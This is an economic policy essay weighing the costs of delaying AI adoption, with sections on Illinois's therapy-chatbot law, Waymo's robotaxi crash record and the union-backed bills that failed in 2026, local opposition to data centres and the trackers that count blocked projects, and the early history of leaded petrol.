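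The evidence of harm comes mainly from general chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested several chatbots, including some sold for therapy, and found that they sometimes went along with delusions or missed signs of suicidal thinking. The Illinois law does little about general chatbots, because residents can still talk to ChatGPT about their problems. If it removes specialised apps and leaves people with general ones, it could increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

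The delay formula uses a yearly net benefit, which in this case could be positive or negative. Suppose that 10,000 people in Illinois would use a good therapy chatbot each year, and that it would lower the disability weight of their illness by 0.1 for ten weeks. That would avert about 190 DALYs a year. A suicide at age 20 accounts for about 60 DALYs, so four extra deaths a year would outweigh the whole benefit, and four prevented deaths would more than double it. The trial was far too small to settle this. Even if none of its 106 chatbot users had come to serious harm, that would rule out only a risk above about 3%, while four deaths among 10,000 users is a risk of 0.04%.

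It is just as hard to tell when Therabot would have become available without the law. It was not on sale when Illinois passed the law, so nobody lost access to it, and it might have needed FDA approval first. Some companies blocked their therapy apps in Illinois, while others changed nothing. Any estimate of the law's cost would therefore depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions. If larger trials take place in the meantime, in Illinois or elsewhere, the delay would let the state decide with better evidence. The law would be easier to defend if it set a standard of evidence that a chatbot could meet.

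### Nurses, and other reasons for slow adoption

Nurses' unions have campaigned against AI in hospitals, with limited effect so far. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association demonstrated in San Francisco against the use of AI by Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital group. Four months later Kaiser announced that doctors at its 40 hospitals would get an AI tool that writes notes on their conversations with patients. The nurses had objected more to software that helps decide how many staff a ward needs, so the announcement doesn't show that they lost on that point. In 2025 Oregon passed a law, supported by its nurses' association, that bars AI systems from using the title of nurse, but hospitals can comply by renaming the product.

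Companies that don't use AI often have simpler reasons. When the US Census Bureau surveyed businesses in late 2023 and early 2024, those with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their work. Many more businesses use AI now, so that survey is a weak guide to current obstacles. Managers may also not know how far campaigns or the fear of lawsuits shaped the products they were offered, so their answers could understate the effect of opposition.

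Reorganising work is a large obstacle even where nobody objects to the tools. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers using the latest tools made 180% more changes to their code but only 30% more software releases. People still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI output does little to make up for a shortage of human work. MIT Sloan, in its account of the research, reports that AI adds most when it also speeds up these later steps.

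These other obstacles reduce the loss that can be blamed on opponents. If a rule kept the latest coding tools from such programmers for a year, the loss would be much closer to the 30% rise in releases than to the 180% rise in coding. It would be smaller still if the extra releases did not lead to more use.

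## Robotaxis: safety records and the cities that keep them out

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software instead of a person. It is the AI case most like Golden Rice, because its supporters can point to a health benefit and its opponents are easy to identify. The benefit is also much better measured, because robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on American streets, whereas no farmer had planted Golden Rice when economists first estimated its value.

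Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest operator. It runs in 15 cities, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, but driverless taxis are still not legal in New York, Boston or Washington.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

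| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 58 for human drivers. A standard calculation for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. The estimate was much less certain after 56.7 million miles, when the reduction was 85% with an interval of 39% to 99%, according to the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website by people who campaign for robotaxis in Washington.

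The human figures come from police records of passenger-car crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it assumes that 32% never reach police records and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage there.

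The comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars, which is appropriate for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average traffic. But many robotaxi trips replace a ride with a professional driver, who is usually sober, and Waymo says no public data exist on how often such drivers crash. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

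Waymo's own researchers developed these methods. Journals have reviewed them, but the latest peer-reviewed crash comparison the company lists covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The company also publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall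 reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, which may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable (Streetsblog USA, 2026). In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo has a good answer to the second point, because its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

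None of these figures measures deaths alone. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. At the dashboard's national average of 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had the same death rate, there would still be about a 12% chance of one death or none.

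If serious crashes fall sharply, deaths will probably fall too, but perhaps not by the same percentage. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A robotaxi can do little to prevent some deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

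### The 2026 recalls

Waymo recalled most or all of its fleet at least four times in 2026. These recalls usually mean a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, with no workshop visit. The recall filed in April covered 3,791 vehicles, after a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026).

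*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that incidents in closed freeway lanes continued after the June recall, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It also issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles, one over the closed lanes and the other because the cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

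NHTSA is also checking whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but most of the incidents reported since then happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The crash record covers surface streets and already includes any injuries these faults caused there, so the faults don't contradict it. But they show that the 95% figure can't be assumed to hold on freeways. All the cars run similar software, so a fault can affect thousands of them at once, but Waymo could also take the whole fleet off freeways very quickly. A city can reverse its decision to admit robotaxis, so it has less to gain from waiting for more evidence.

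### RAND's case for an early start

In 2017 nobody had a crash record like this, so researchers used models to study how safe driverless cars should be before they went on sale. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND simulated 500 futures, and their report *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early release | Late release |
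|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future they simulated, and over the short term in most.

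Imperfect cars account for few of the lives saved in the early-release scenario, although the title of RAND's report, *The Enemy of Good*, suggests that they save many. If the cars' safety and their share of traffic both rise in a straight line, only about 7% of the lives saved in that scenario are saved before 2035. Near-perfect cars save the rest, and they are more common in that scenario because people began buying self-driving cars 20 years sooner. (This simplified version makes early release 1.9 times as good as late release, the same ratio as RAND's.) The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that waiting for better cars also delays their spread by many years.

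Safety improved faster than the model's early scenario assumed. By 2026 Waymo's injury crash rate was 82% below that of human drivers, although only on surface streets and in cities with little snow. Cities are therefore being asked to accept cars that are already much safer than human drivers under those conditions, without having to count on later improvements.

Adoption has been far slower than Kalra and Groves assumed. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and Waymo now drives about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. They also assumed that cars improve faster when many are on the road, but Waymo achieved its safety record with fewer than 5,000. If a few thousand cars are enough, a ban in one city may do little to slow the technology's improvement elsewhere.

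Kalra warned that a crash could provoke a backlash and halt the whole industry, so the best time to release the cars was probably between the two extremes. A smaller backlash followed a crash in October 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another driver had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors left the robotaxi business about a year later, but Waymo continued to expand.

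Kalra's husband had co-founded the driverless vehicle company Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

### How bills failed in 2026

Drivers' unions are the most visible opponents of robotaxis. Their members would bear concentrated losses, which Olson thought made groups easy to organise. But bills fail for many reasons, and the evidence that unions stopped them is stronger in some places than in others.

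New York Governor Kathy Hochul put a measure in her budget that would have let robotaxi companies operate outside New York City, but withdrew it on 19 February 2026. Her spokesperson said that conversations with "stakeholders, including in the legislature" had shown that the measure did not have enough support, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, had argued that job losses elsewhere in the state would spread to the city.

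This is good evidence that opposition stopped the measure, but the governor's office did not say whose opposition mattered. Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reports that the withdrawal surprised observers because outside pressure had not yet peaked and neither chamber had published its own budget. An opponent in the Assembly said that she and her colleagues had not met to discuss the proposal and that the governor was probably hearing from people outside the legislature. Uber supports another opponent, the Independent Drivers Guild. A driverless rival could hurt Uber's business, so the opposition may partly be a case of an existing company protecting its market, as in Comin and Hobijn's model.

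Massachusetts privately dropped its plan to allow driverless cars. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, discussed the provision with union leaders in April and May 2026, and they rejected it. The governor then left it out of her economic development bill, and neither chamber added it, according to Bennett (2026), in *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*. The *Boston Globe* revealed the episode on 30 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays the *Globe*'s account and names the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, as one of the groups at the meetings.

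The order of events strongly suggests that the unions were decisive, but Paley has not confirmed this publicly, saying only that hearing from labour, employers and others is essential. The unions also stopped only a proposal, which the legislature might not have passed anyway. They have continued to campaign locally. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that drivers' unions held a rally in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October, and that several groups warned a Transportation Committee there about the risks.

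Washington has the clearest record because council members voted and gave their reasons. Charles Allen, chair of the council's transport committee, introduced a robotaxi bill in May 2026. WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) reported that 81 witnesses testified at a hearing in July. Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) reported that the Teamsters and three other unions protested outside. Allen then rewrote the bill to give Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively and to limit robotaxis to 200 per company and 800 in all.

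The bill failed on 12 November when the committee split 3–3, so one more vote in favour would have let it continue. Zachary Parker, who voted against it, said he supported bringing in driverless vehicles but worried about existing jobs. Ibrahim reports in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that Parker also said he had heard from "our friends in labor" that vehicles carrying up to ten passengers could destroy unionised transit work. If those concerns changed his vote, the unions decided the outcome. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, gave a different reason, saying that the technology was still being tested and that Washington should not be "a guinea pig".

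The unions had less to do with Washington's earlier delay. A 2020 law required the city's transport department to complete a safety study by late 2022, and according to the dashboard's timeline, the department caused the first delay by missing that deadline.

In Minnesota, the evidence suggests that unions were not the obstacle to a deal on robotaxis. *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Brad Tabke, a Democratic committee chair, said Republicans wanted the industry's wording, Democrats wanted safety rules, and the two sides had come close to agreeing. Waymo had expected difficulty because power in the legislature was evenly divided. A drivers' association said its members were anxious, but nothing in the report suggests that the association prevented a deal.

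Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) says that bills to legalise driverless vehicles failed in every state where legislators introduced them that year, and names seven, including Illinois, Oregon and Virginia. American legislatures reject or ignore most bills, so a list of failures does not show who caused them. Supporters of the bills may exaggerate the unions' power in order to blame them, and opponents may do so to impress members and politicians.

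### How many lives a ban costs

Washington had about 50 road deaths a year in 2023 and 2024. In an earlier update covering 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that cause serious or fatal injuries. Campaigners can multiply the two to claim that robotaxis would save 46 lives a year, but only by assuming that the reduction applies equally to deaths and, much more importantly, that robotaxis replace every vehicle in the city.

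| Share of Washington's traffic | Lives saved a year at 92% |
|---|---|
| All of it | 46 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 800 robotaxis, about 1.3% | 0.6 |

The last row uses the rewritten bill's cap of 800 cars. Waymo drove over 4 million miles a week with about 3,800 cars, or roughly 55,000 miles per car each year. At that rate, 800 cars would cover 44 million miles a year, compared with about 3.5 billion for all the city's traffic. If the reduction in deaths were 80% instead of 92%, the 5% estimate would fall only from 2.3 to 2. The dashboard also shows 25 road deaths in 2025, and if that lower level lasts, every figure in the table should be halved.

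The benefit looks larger when it includes injuries, which Waymo has measured. If Washington's streets were like those where Waymo already operates, 800 robotaxis replacing human driving would prevent about nine serious or fatal crashes a year and about 136 crashes with any injury.

The dashboard is meant to show readers the harm from delay. Its live counter uses more cautious assumptions than the 46-life calculation, applying an 85% reduction to 10% of traffic to get about four lives a year. But the website also displays 44 preventable deaths a year under "full deployment", and its timeline puts the city's total road deaths, which reach 135 by March 2026, next to each political setback. A reader could easily mistake 44 or 135 for the number of people the delay killed.

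The counter has other problems. Its 85% figure comes from a study of 7.1 million miles and refers to crashes with any injury, not deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives that study's result as 80%. The counter also assumes that robotaxis would have had 10% of traffic from January 2023, but Waymo did not start testing in Washington until April 2024. Waymo took 12 months to go from testing to commercial service in Los Angeles, and at that pace Washington would have had robotaxis in April 2025. Starting the count then, with the dashboard's other assumptions unchanged, cuts its estimate of preventable deaths up to March 2026 from about 11 to about two.

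The November vote did not cause any immediate deaths either. The bill would not have allowed paid rides before 2028, so any harm from the vote would begin then, and only if the council fails to pass a replacement in time. Robotaxis would also take years to reach even 5% of traffic, and in the delay formula most of the loss would come from delaying that growth.

If Waymo sends the cars it can't use in Washington to another city, the national safety loss depends on which city gets them. A million miles of robotaxi driving prevents about 0.37 serious crashes in San Francisco but about 0.09 in Phoenix, where human drivers have fewer serious crashes. If Waymo can instead build more cars whenever a city allows them, the loss in Washington isn't offset by fewer crashes elsewhere.

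### Jobs, transit and other objections

Jobs are the unions' main concern. Washington has about 35,000 gig workers, though not all of them drive passengers, according to Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* (2026). Crystal Middleton, a security officer, told the July hearing that she drives for Uber and Lyft for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift to pay for groceries and her phone. Waymo replied that it would also create jobs, expanding its local workforce from dozens to hundreds. Even then, far more people now earn some of their income from driving than would get the new jobs.

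A Lyft manager, Marissa Tuell, told the council that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers and that she expected human drivers and robotaxis to work side by side. Working side by side is plausible for some years, especially with a cap of 800 cars. But tellers still had other work once machines handed out cash, whereas a robotaxi does nearly everything a taxi driver is paid for.

Allen's first version of the bill offered a training fund as compensation for drivers who would lose income. It included a tax of 15 cents a mile, which would raise about $6.6 million a year from 800 robotaxis, or about $190 for each of 35,000 gig workers. Permit fees would add more, but much less than the income a regular driver could lose. That gap may explain why the offer did not persuade the unions. Much of the drivers' loss would go to passengers as lower fares or to companies as profits, so the net cost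 to society would be smaller than the cost to drivers.

Conner Cummings, who spoke for a disability charity, said that people like him who can't drive would find it much easier to get around with robotaxis, and that many autistic people would be more comfortable without a stranger in the car.

Public transport unions expect to lose passengers to robotaxis, which could also increase traffic. Brian Wivell of the Amalgamated Transit Union argued at the hearing that robotaxis would encourage people to live farther from work. Ibrahim cites a study in *Transportation Research Record* that found public transport could compete with shared driverless cars where the service was good. The mileage tax was partly meant to discourage companies from letting cars drive around empty.

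Extra traffic could also reduce the safety benefit. A robotaxi that replaces a train journey adds a small risk of a crash without removing a human driver from the road. At Waymo's current crash rates, injury crashes still fall as long as robotaxis replace at least 18 miles of human driving for every 100 miles they travel. Congestion could become a serious problem well before crashes did, but cities can impose congestion charges without banning the cars.

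Jaime Contreras of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU told Reason that under the bill, money that could stay in Washington would go to Waymo executives in Silicon Valley. Waymo is much larger than its robotaxi competitors, so it might be able to raise prices once human drivers had left. But keeping every robotaxi company out would protect Uber and Lyft's market position. Washington's cap of 200 cars per company would have limited Waymo's share, but the $6 million permit could have discouraged smaller rivals.

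Opponents also worry about surveillance, because robotaxis constantly film the streets around them. Police in San Francisco and Arizona have used warrants to obtain Waymo's footage. A city could limit how long companies keep recordings and require a warrant for each request.

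## Data centres: counts of blocked and delayed projects

Companies train and run their AI models in data centres, so a town that refuses one delays some of the computing power that AI products in general depend on, whereas a city that keeps out robotaxis delays one use of AI. Several organisations count these refusals and add up the announced value of the projects. Their totals run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the loss from delay is probably a small fraction of that.

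### Why a town can stop a data centre

Common complaints about proposed sites include higher power bills, water use, noise, falling property values and loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Republican officials more often criticise tax breaks and strain on the power grid, while Democrats emphasise the environment. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to that dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

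Opponents can block or delay projects with little money because most permits are local. A developer often needs a council to rezone the land, and the White House has limited control over that decision. In October 2024 officials in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from the town's zoning rules, which stopped a $1.5 billion project. Officials who approve a project may also lose their jobs. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it.

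Olson's theory only partly explains this, because developers are also a small group with a lot at stake. In the November 2026 elections, technology companies and their allies lost almost every local vote on data centres. They had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an opposition group that Mother Jones cites. Residents won because they were a majority in the places that controlled the land.

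### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for data centre projects that met opposition. It calls a project "blocked" if local authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if opposition, a lawsuit or a longer review disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

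Data Center Watch's first report, which covered research up to March 2025, found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives a total of at least $156 billion for 2025, although the same summary also uses $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports almost as much for the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total then fell by nearly half in the second quarter.

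Two other counts for the third quarter cover only cancellations. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's count, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the count by Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Dozens | At least $156 billion |
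| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion |

The two figures for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap considers even its own figure an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. A few very large projects can also change the total substantially. One in Arizona accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion in Data Center Watch's first list of blocked projects, and one in Virginia accounted for $24.7 billion of the $46 billion delayed. A rise or fall from one quarter to the next is therefore weak evidence about the strength of the opposition.

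Cancellations are easiest to attribute to opposition when a council votes. Of Relae's 16 cancellations, seven were formal denials and four followed zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five and may have had financial reasons as well. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone for a delay oversimplifies, because power supply, regulation and the market also matter. News stories that quote its totals often omit this warning. Data Center Watch sells the full project data for recent quarters, so readers who see only the free summaries can't check which projects are in the total or whether a project appears in two quarters.

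### What happened to the blocked projects

Some "blocked" projects soon came back. The developer Tract withdrew the $14 billion Arizona project in May 2024, after residents objected to tall buildings and noise. Three months later it announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a different site as a separate project, so it kept the $14 billion in its blocked total. If the second project replaced the first, the opponents made Tract move the project and delayed it somewhat, and under $4 billion of the original $18 billion was still blocked.

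In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a $500 million data centre in November 2024. In February 2025 it proposed a building a third of the size on the same site, farther from homes. This is an example of a changed product, one of the four outcomes that opposition can have.

Many other projects would never have opened even without opponents, because developers often announce more than they can build. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reports that analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* notes that one count of planned AI data centres comes to 633 gigawatts (GW), nearly ten times the capacity of all the data centres now operating in the United States.

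### From announced value to a loss

A developer who is refused a permit keeps most of the money it planned to spend and can invest it elsewhere. Society loses the net value of the data centre, meaning its benefits minus the cost of building and running it, for as long as the delay lasts.

As an illustration, suppose that the $130 billion of projects from the first quarter of 2026 has a net value of 20% of its cost, or $26 billion. Suppose also that opponents delay every project by one year. The discount rate is 8% here, because private investors demand a higher return than the British Treasury uses for public projects. The delay formula then gives:

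loss = $26 billion × (1 − e^(−0.08)) = about $2.0 billion

This is 1.5% of the headline figure. The 20% and the one-year delay are both assumptions, so other values are worth testing.

| Change to the example | Loss due to opponents |
|---|---|
| None | $2.0 billion |
| Net value is 50% of cost | $5.0 billion |
| Only 35% of the projects would have gone ahead anyway | $0.7 billion |
| The grid connection would have been six months late regardless | $1.0 billion |
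| Half of the projects never go ahead anywhere | $14.0 billion |

The last row matters most. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled, but it did not establish how many of the developers built somewhere else. The loss is close to the figure in the top row if most of them did, and several times larger if they gave up and nobody else built instead. If companies are building more data centres than customers will pay for, the net value could also be negative, and a delay would save money.

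### Moratoria and the November votes

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new projects, usually to give officials time to write rules. More than 500 local jurisdictions had adopted moratoria or bans before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Some had no proposed data centre to stop, such as Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month pause, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Such a pause costs almost nothing unless it deters a developer who would have come. Santa Fe County in New Mexico is using an 18-month pause to write land-use and environmental rules, so its delay has some option value. The moratorium in Independence County, Arkansas, lasts until 2031. That is a long time for writing rules, but officials there say that the water supply is limited.

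States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres that need 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it. New York later became the first state to impose a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who a year earlier had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", paused new grid connections and ordered an audit of projects.

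The Texas pause shows why an announced restriction is a poor measure of delay. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits, and that officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Gina Hinojosa, who ran against Abbott and won, said the pause was "in name only" and promised a real moratorium.

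On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Many of the measures are much narrower than the bans some headlines described. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that a common type caps a project's power demand, typically at 25 MW, and that others last only a limited period, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits will largely go ahead in Ohio, which had the most measures.

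Polls suggest that these votes reflect general opinion. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Heatmap's August poll found 75%, whereas Americans had been about evenly split a year earlier. Results vary somewhat with the wording and the place. A poll by Ohio Northern University found 55% of Ohio adults opposed, and the Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans would be uncomfortable with a data centre in their area, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

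### Has AI capacity fallen behind?

Nobody appears to have measured how much computing capacity AI companies lack because of opposition. The closest evidence is a count of construction starts in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which used satellite images to identify when builders began the foundations and steel of each data centre. Builders started 8.4 GW in the third quarter of 2026, down 28% from 11.7 GW in the second. That was still 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. About 58 GW is under construction, compared with 65 GW in operation.

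A fall of 28% in one quarter could have many causes. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30–50% of the data centres due to open that year would be late, and listed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition among the causes (reported in Hiar (2026), *Data center construction delays grow*). SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual data centres, rejects the claim that half of the year's capacity is late, though it agrees that some projects are. Data Center Watch says opposition contributed to an earlier slowdown, at the end of 2025, but Construction Owners reports that Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, attributes that slowdown to the queue for grid connections.

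It is also too early for most of the effect to appear. A data centre opens about two years after the decision to build it, so most projects that councils refused in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later. An investor quoted in Dabbs's *The election's data center glitch* expects the projects already under construction to keep builders busy through 2028. The new state pauses could have a much larger effect after that. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and Cleanview calculates that those states hold 41% of planned American capacity. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned data centres. Both figures are shares of announced plans, many of which would have failed anyway, and developers could move others to a neighbouring state.

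A good study would compare towns that restricted data centres with similar towns that did not. Economists often use close votes for this, because chance largely decides which side wins. That will be difficult here, since about 77% of voters across all the November measures chose restriction and few contests were close.

If capacity falls short, existing data centres will become more valuable. Companies leased a record 18 GW worldwide in the third quarter while the share of empty space fell sharply, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). National Law Review expects owners with approved sites to face less competition and charge higher rents. AI companies and their customers would pay those rents, so part of their loss would be a gain to the owners.

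### What residents avoid

The loss must be weighed against the harm that residents avoid. In the illustrative example, a delay costing $2.0 billion across 75 projects comes to about $27 million per project. If a typical site would affect 10,000 homes, the delay is worthwhile only if each household would pay about $2,700 to avoid a year of noise, pollution and other nuisance. That seems high for noise alone, but could be reasonable near a site that burns gas for its own power or draws on a scarce water supply. If the developer builds in another town instead, the harm moves there too, and the total falls only if the new site has fewer people nearby or more water.

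If a utility upgrades the grid for a data centre and raises all its customers' bills to cover it, the cost of the upgrade should be subtracted once from the project's benefits. Who pays that cost is a separate question of fairness. Making the developer pay would remove a common objection without stopping the project. The same applies to tax breaks, which move money from local taxpayers to the developer.

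Compensation is easier for data centres than in Comin and Hobijn's model, because the developer already exists and can pay before the council votes. *The Washington Post*, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, argues that voters were "demanding better terms" rather than rejecting data centres outright. Several of the measures fit that description, but a ban doesn't. Residents may distrust an offer if their officials have signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer. Some states now restrict these agreements.

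The industry's estimates of what towns give up by blocking data centres are no more reliable than the trackers' totals. In one study, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation estimated data centre investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. That includes money companies have already spent, and most of the permitted projects will continue, so blocking new projects would forfeit only part of the total.

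### Would slower building make AI safer?

People who want to slow the development of the most capable AI systems to allow more time for safety work could see the lost computing power as a benefit. If the one-year delay in the example lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 5,000, it would prevent $2.0 billion of expected damage, enough to cover its cost.

But local opposition is poorly suited to this purpose. A zoning rule limits a building's size or power demand, not what its computers do. A company short of capacity could serve fewer customers and keep training its most capable models. Training is also easier to move. Stanislav Kazanov of Innowise, a software consultancy, told Sunnucks that data centres that answer users' requests need to stay near those users, while those that train models are more likely to go abroad, for example to Malaysia or India. If he is right,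 American opposition could push the riskiest work out of reach of American safety rules while slowing ordinary uses of AI.

The time gained would also have to be useful. Officials are using their moratoria to deal with water, noise and power bills, so others would have to do any safety research in those months.

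## Industry opposition to safety rules, from leaded petrol to AI laws

Residents and unions mostly try to stop a product, while companies that already sell one are more likely to fight the rules about it. Leaded petrol and airbags are useful older cases because regulators have since measured what the rules achieved, whereas the first American laws on the most capable AI systems took effect only in 2026.

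### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead solved the problem. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets, and the Surgeon General asked GM whether it had considered this. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote Midgley's answer that GM had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data.

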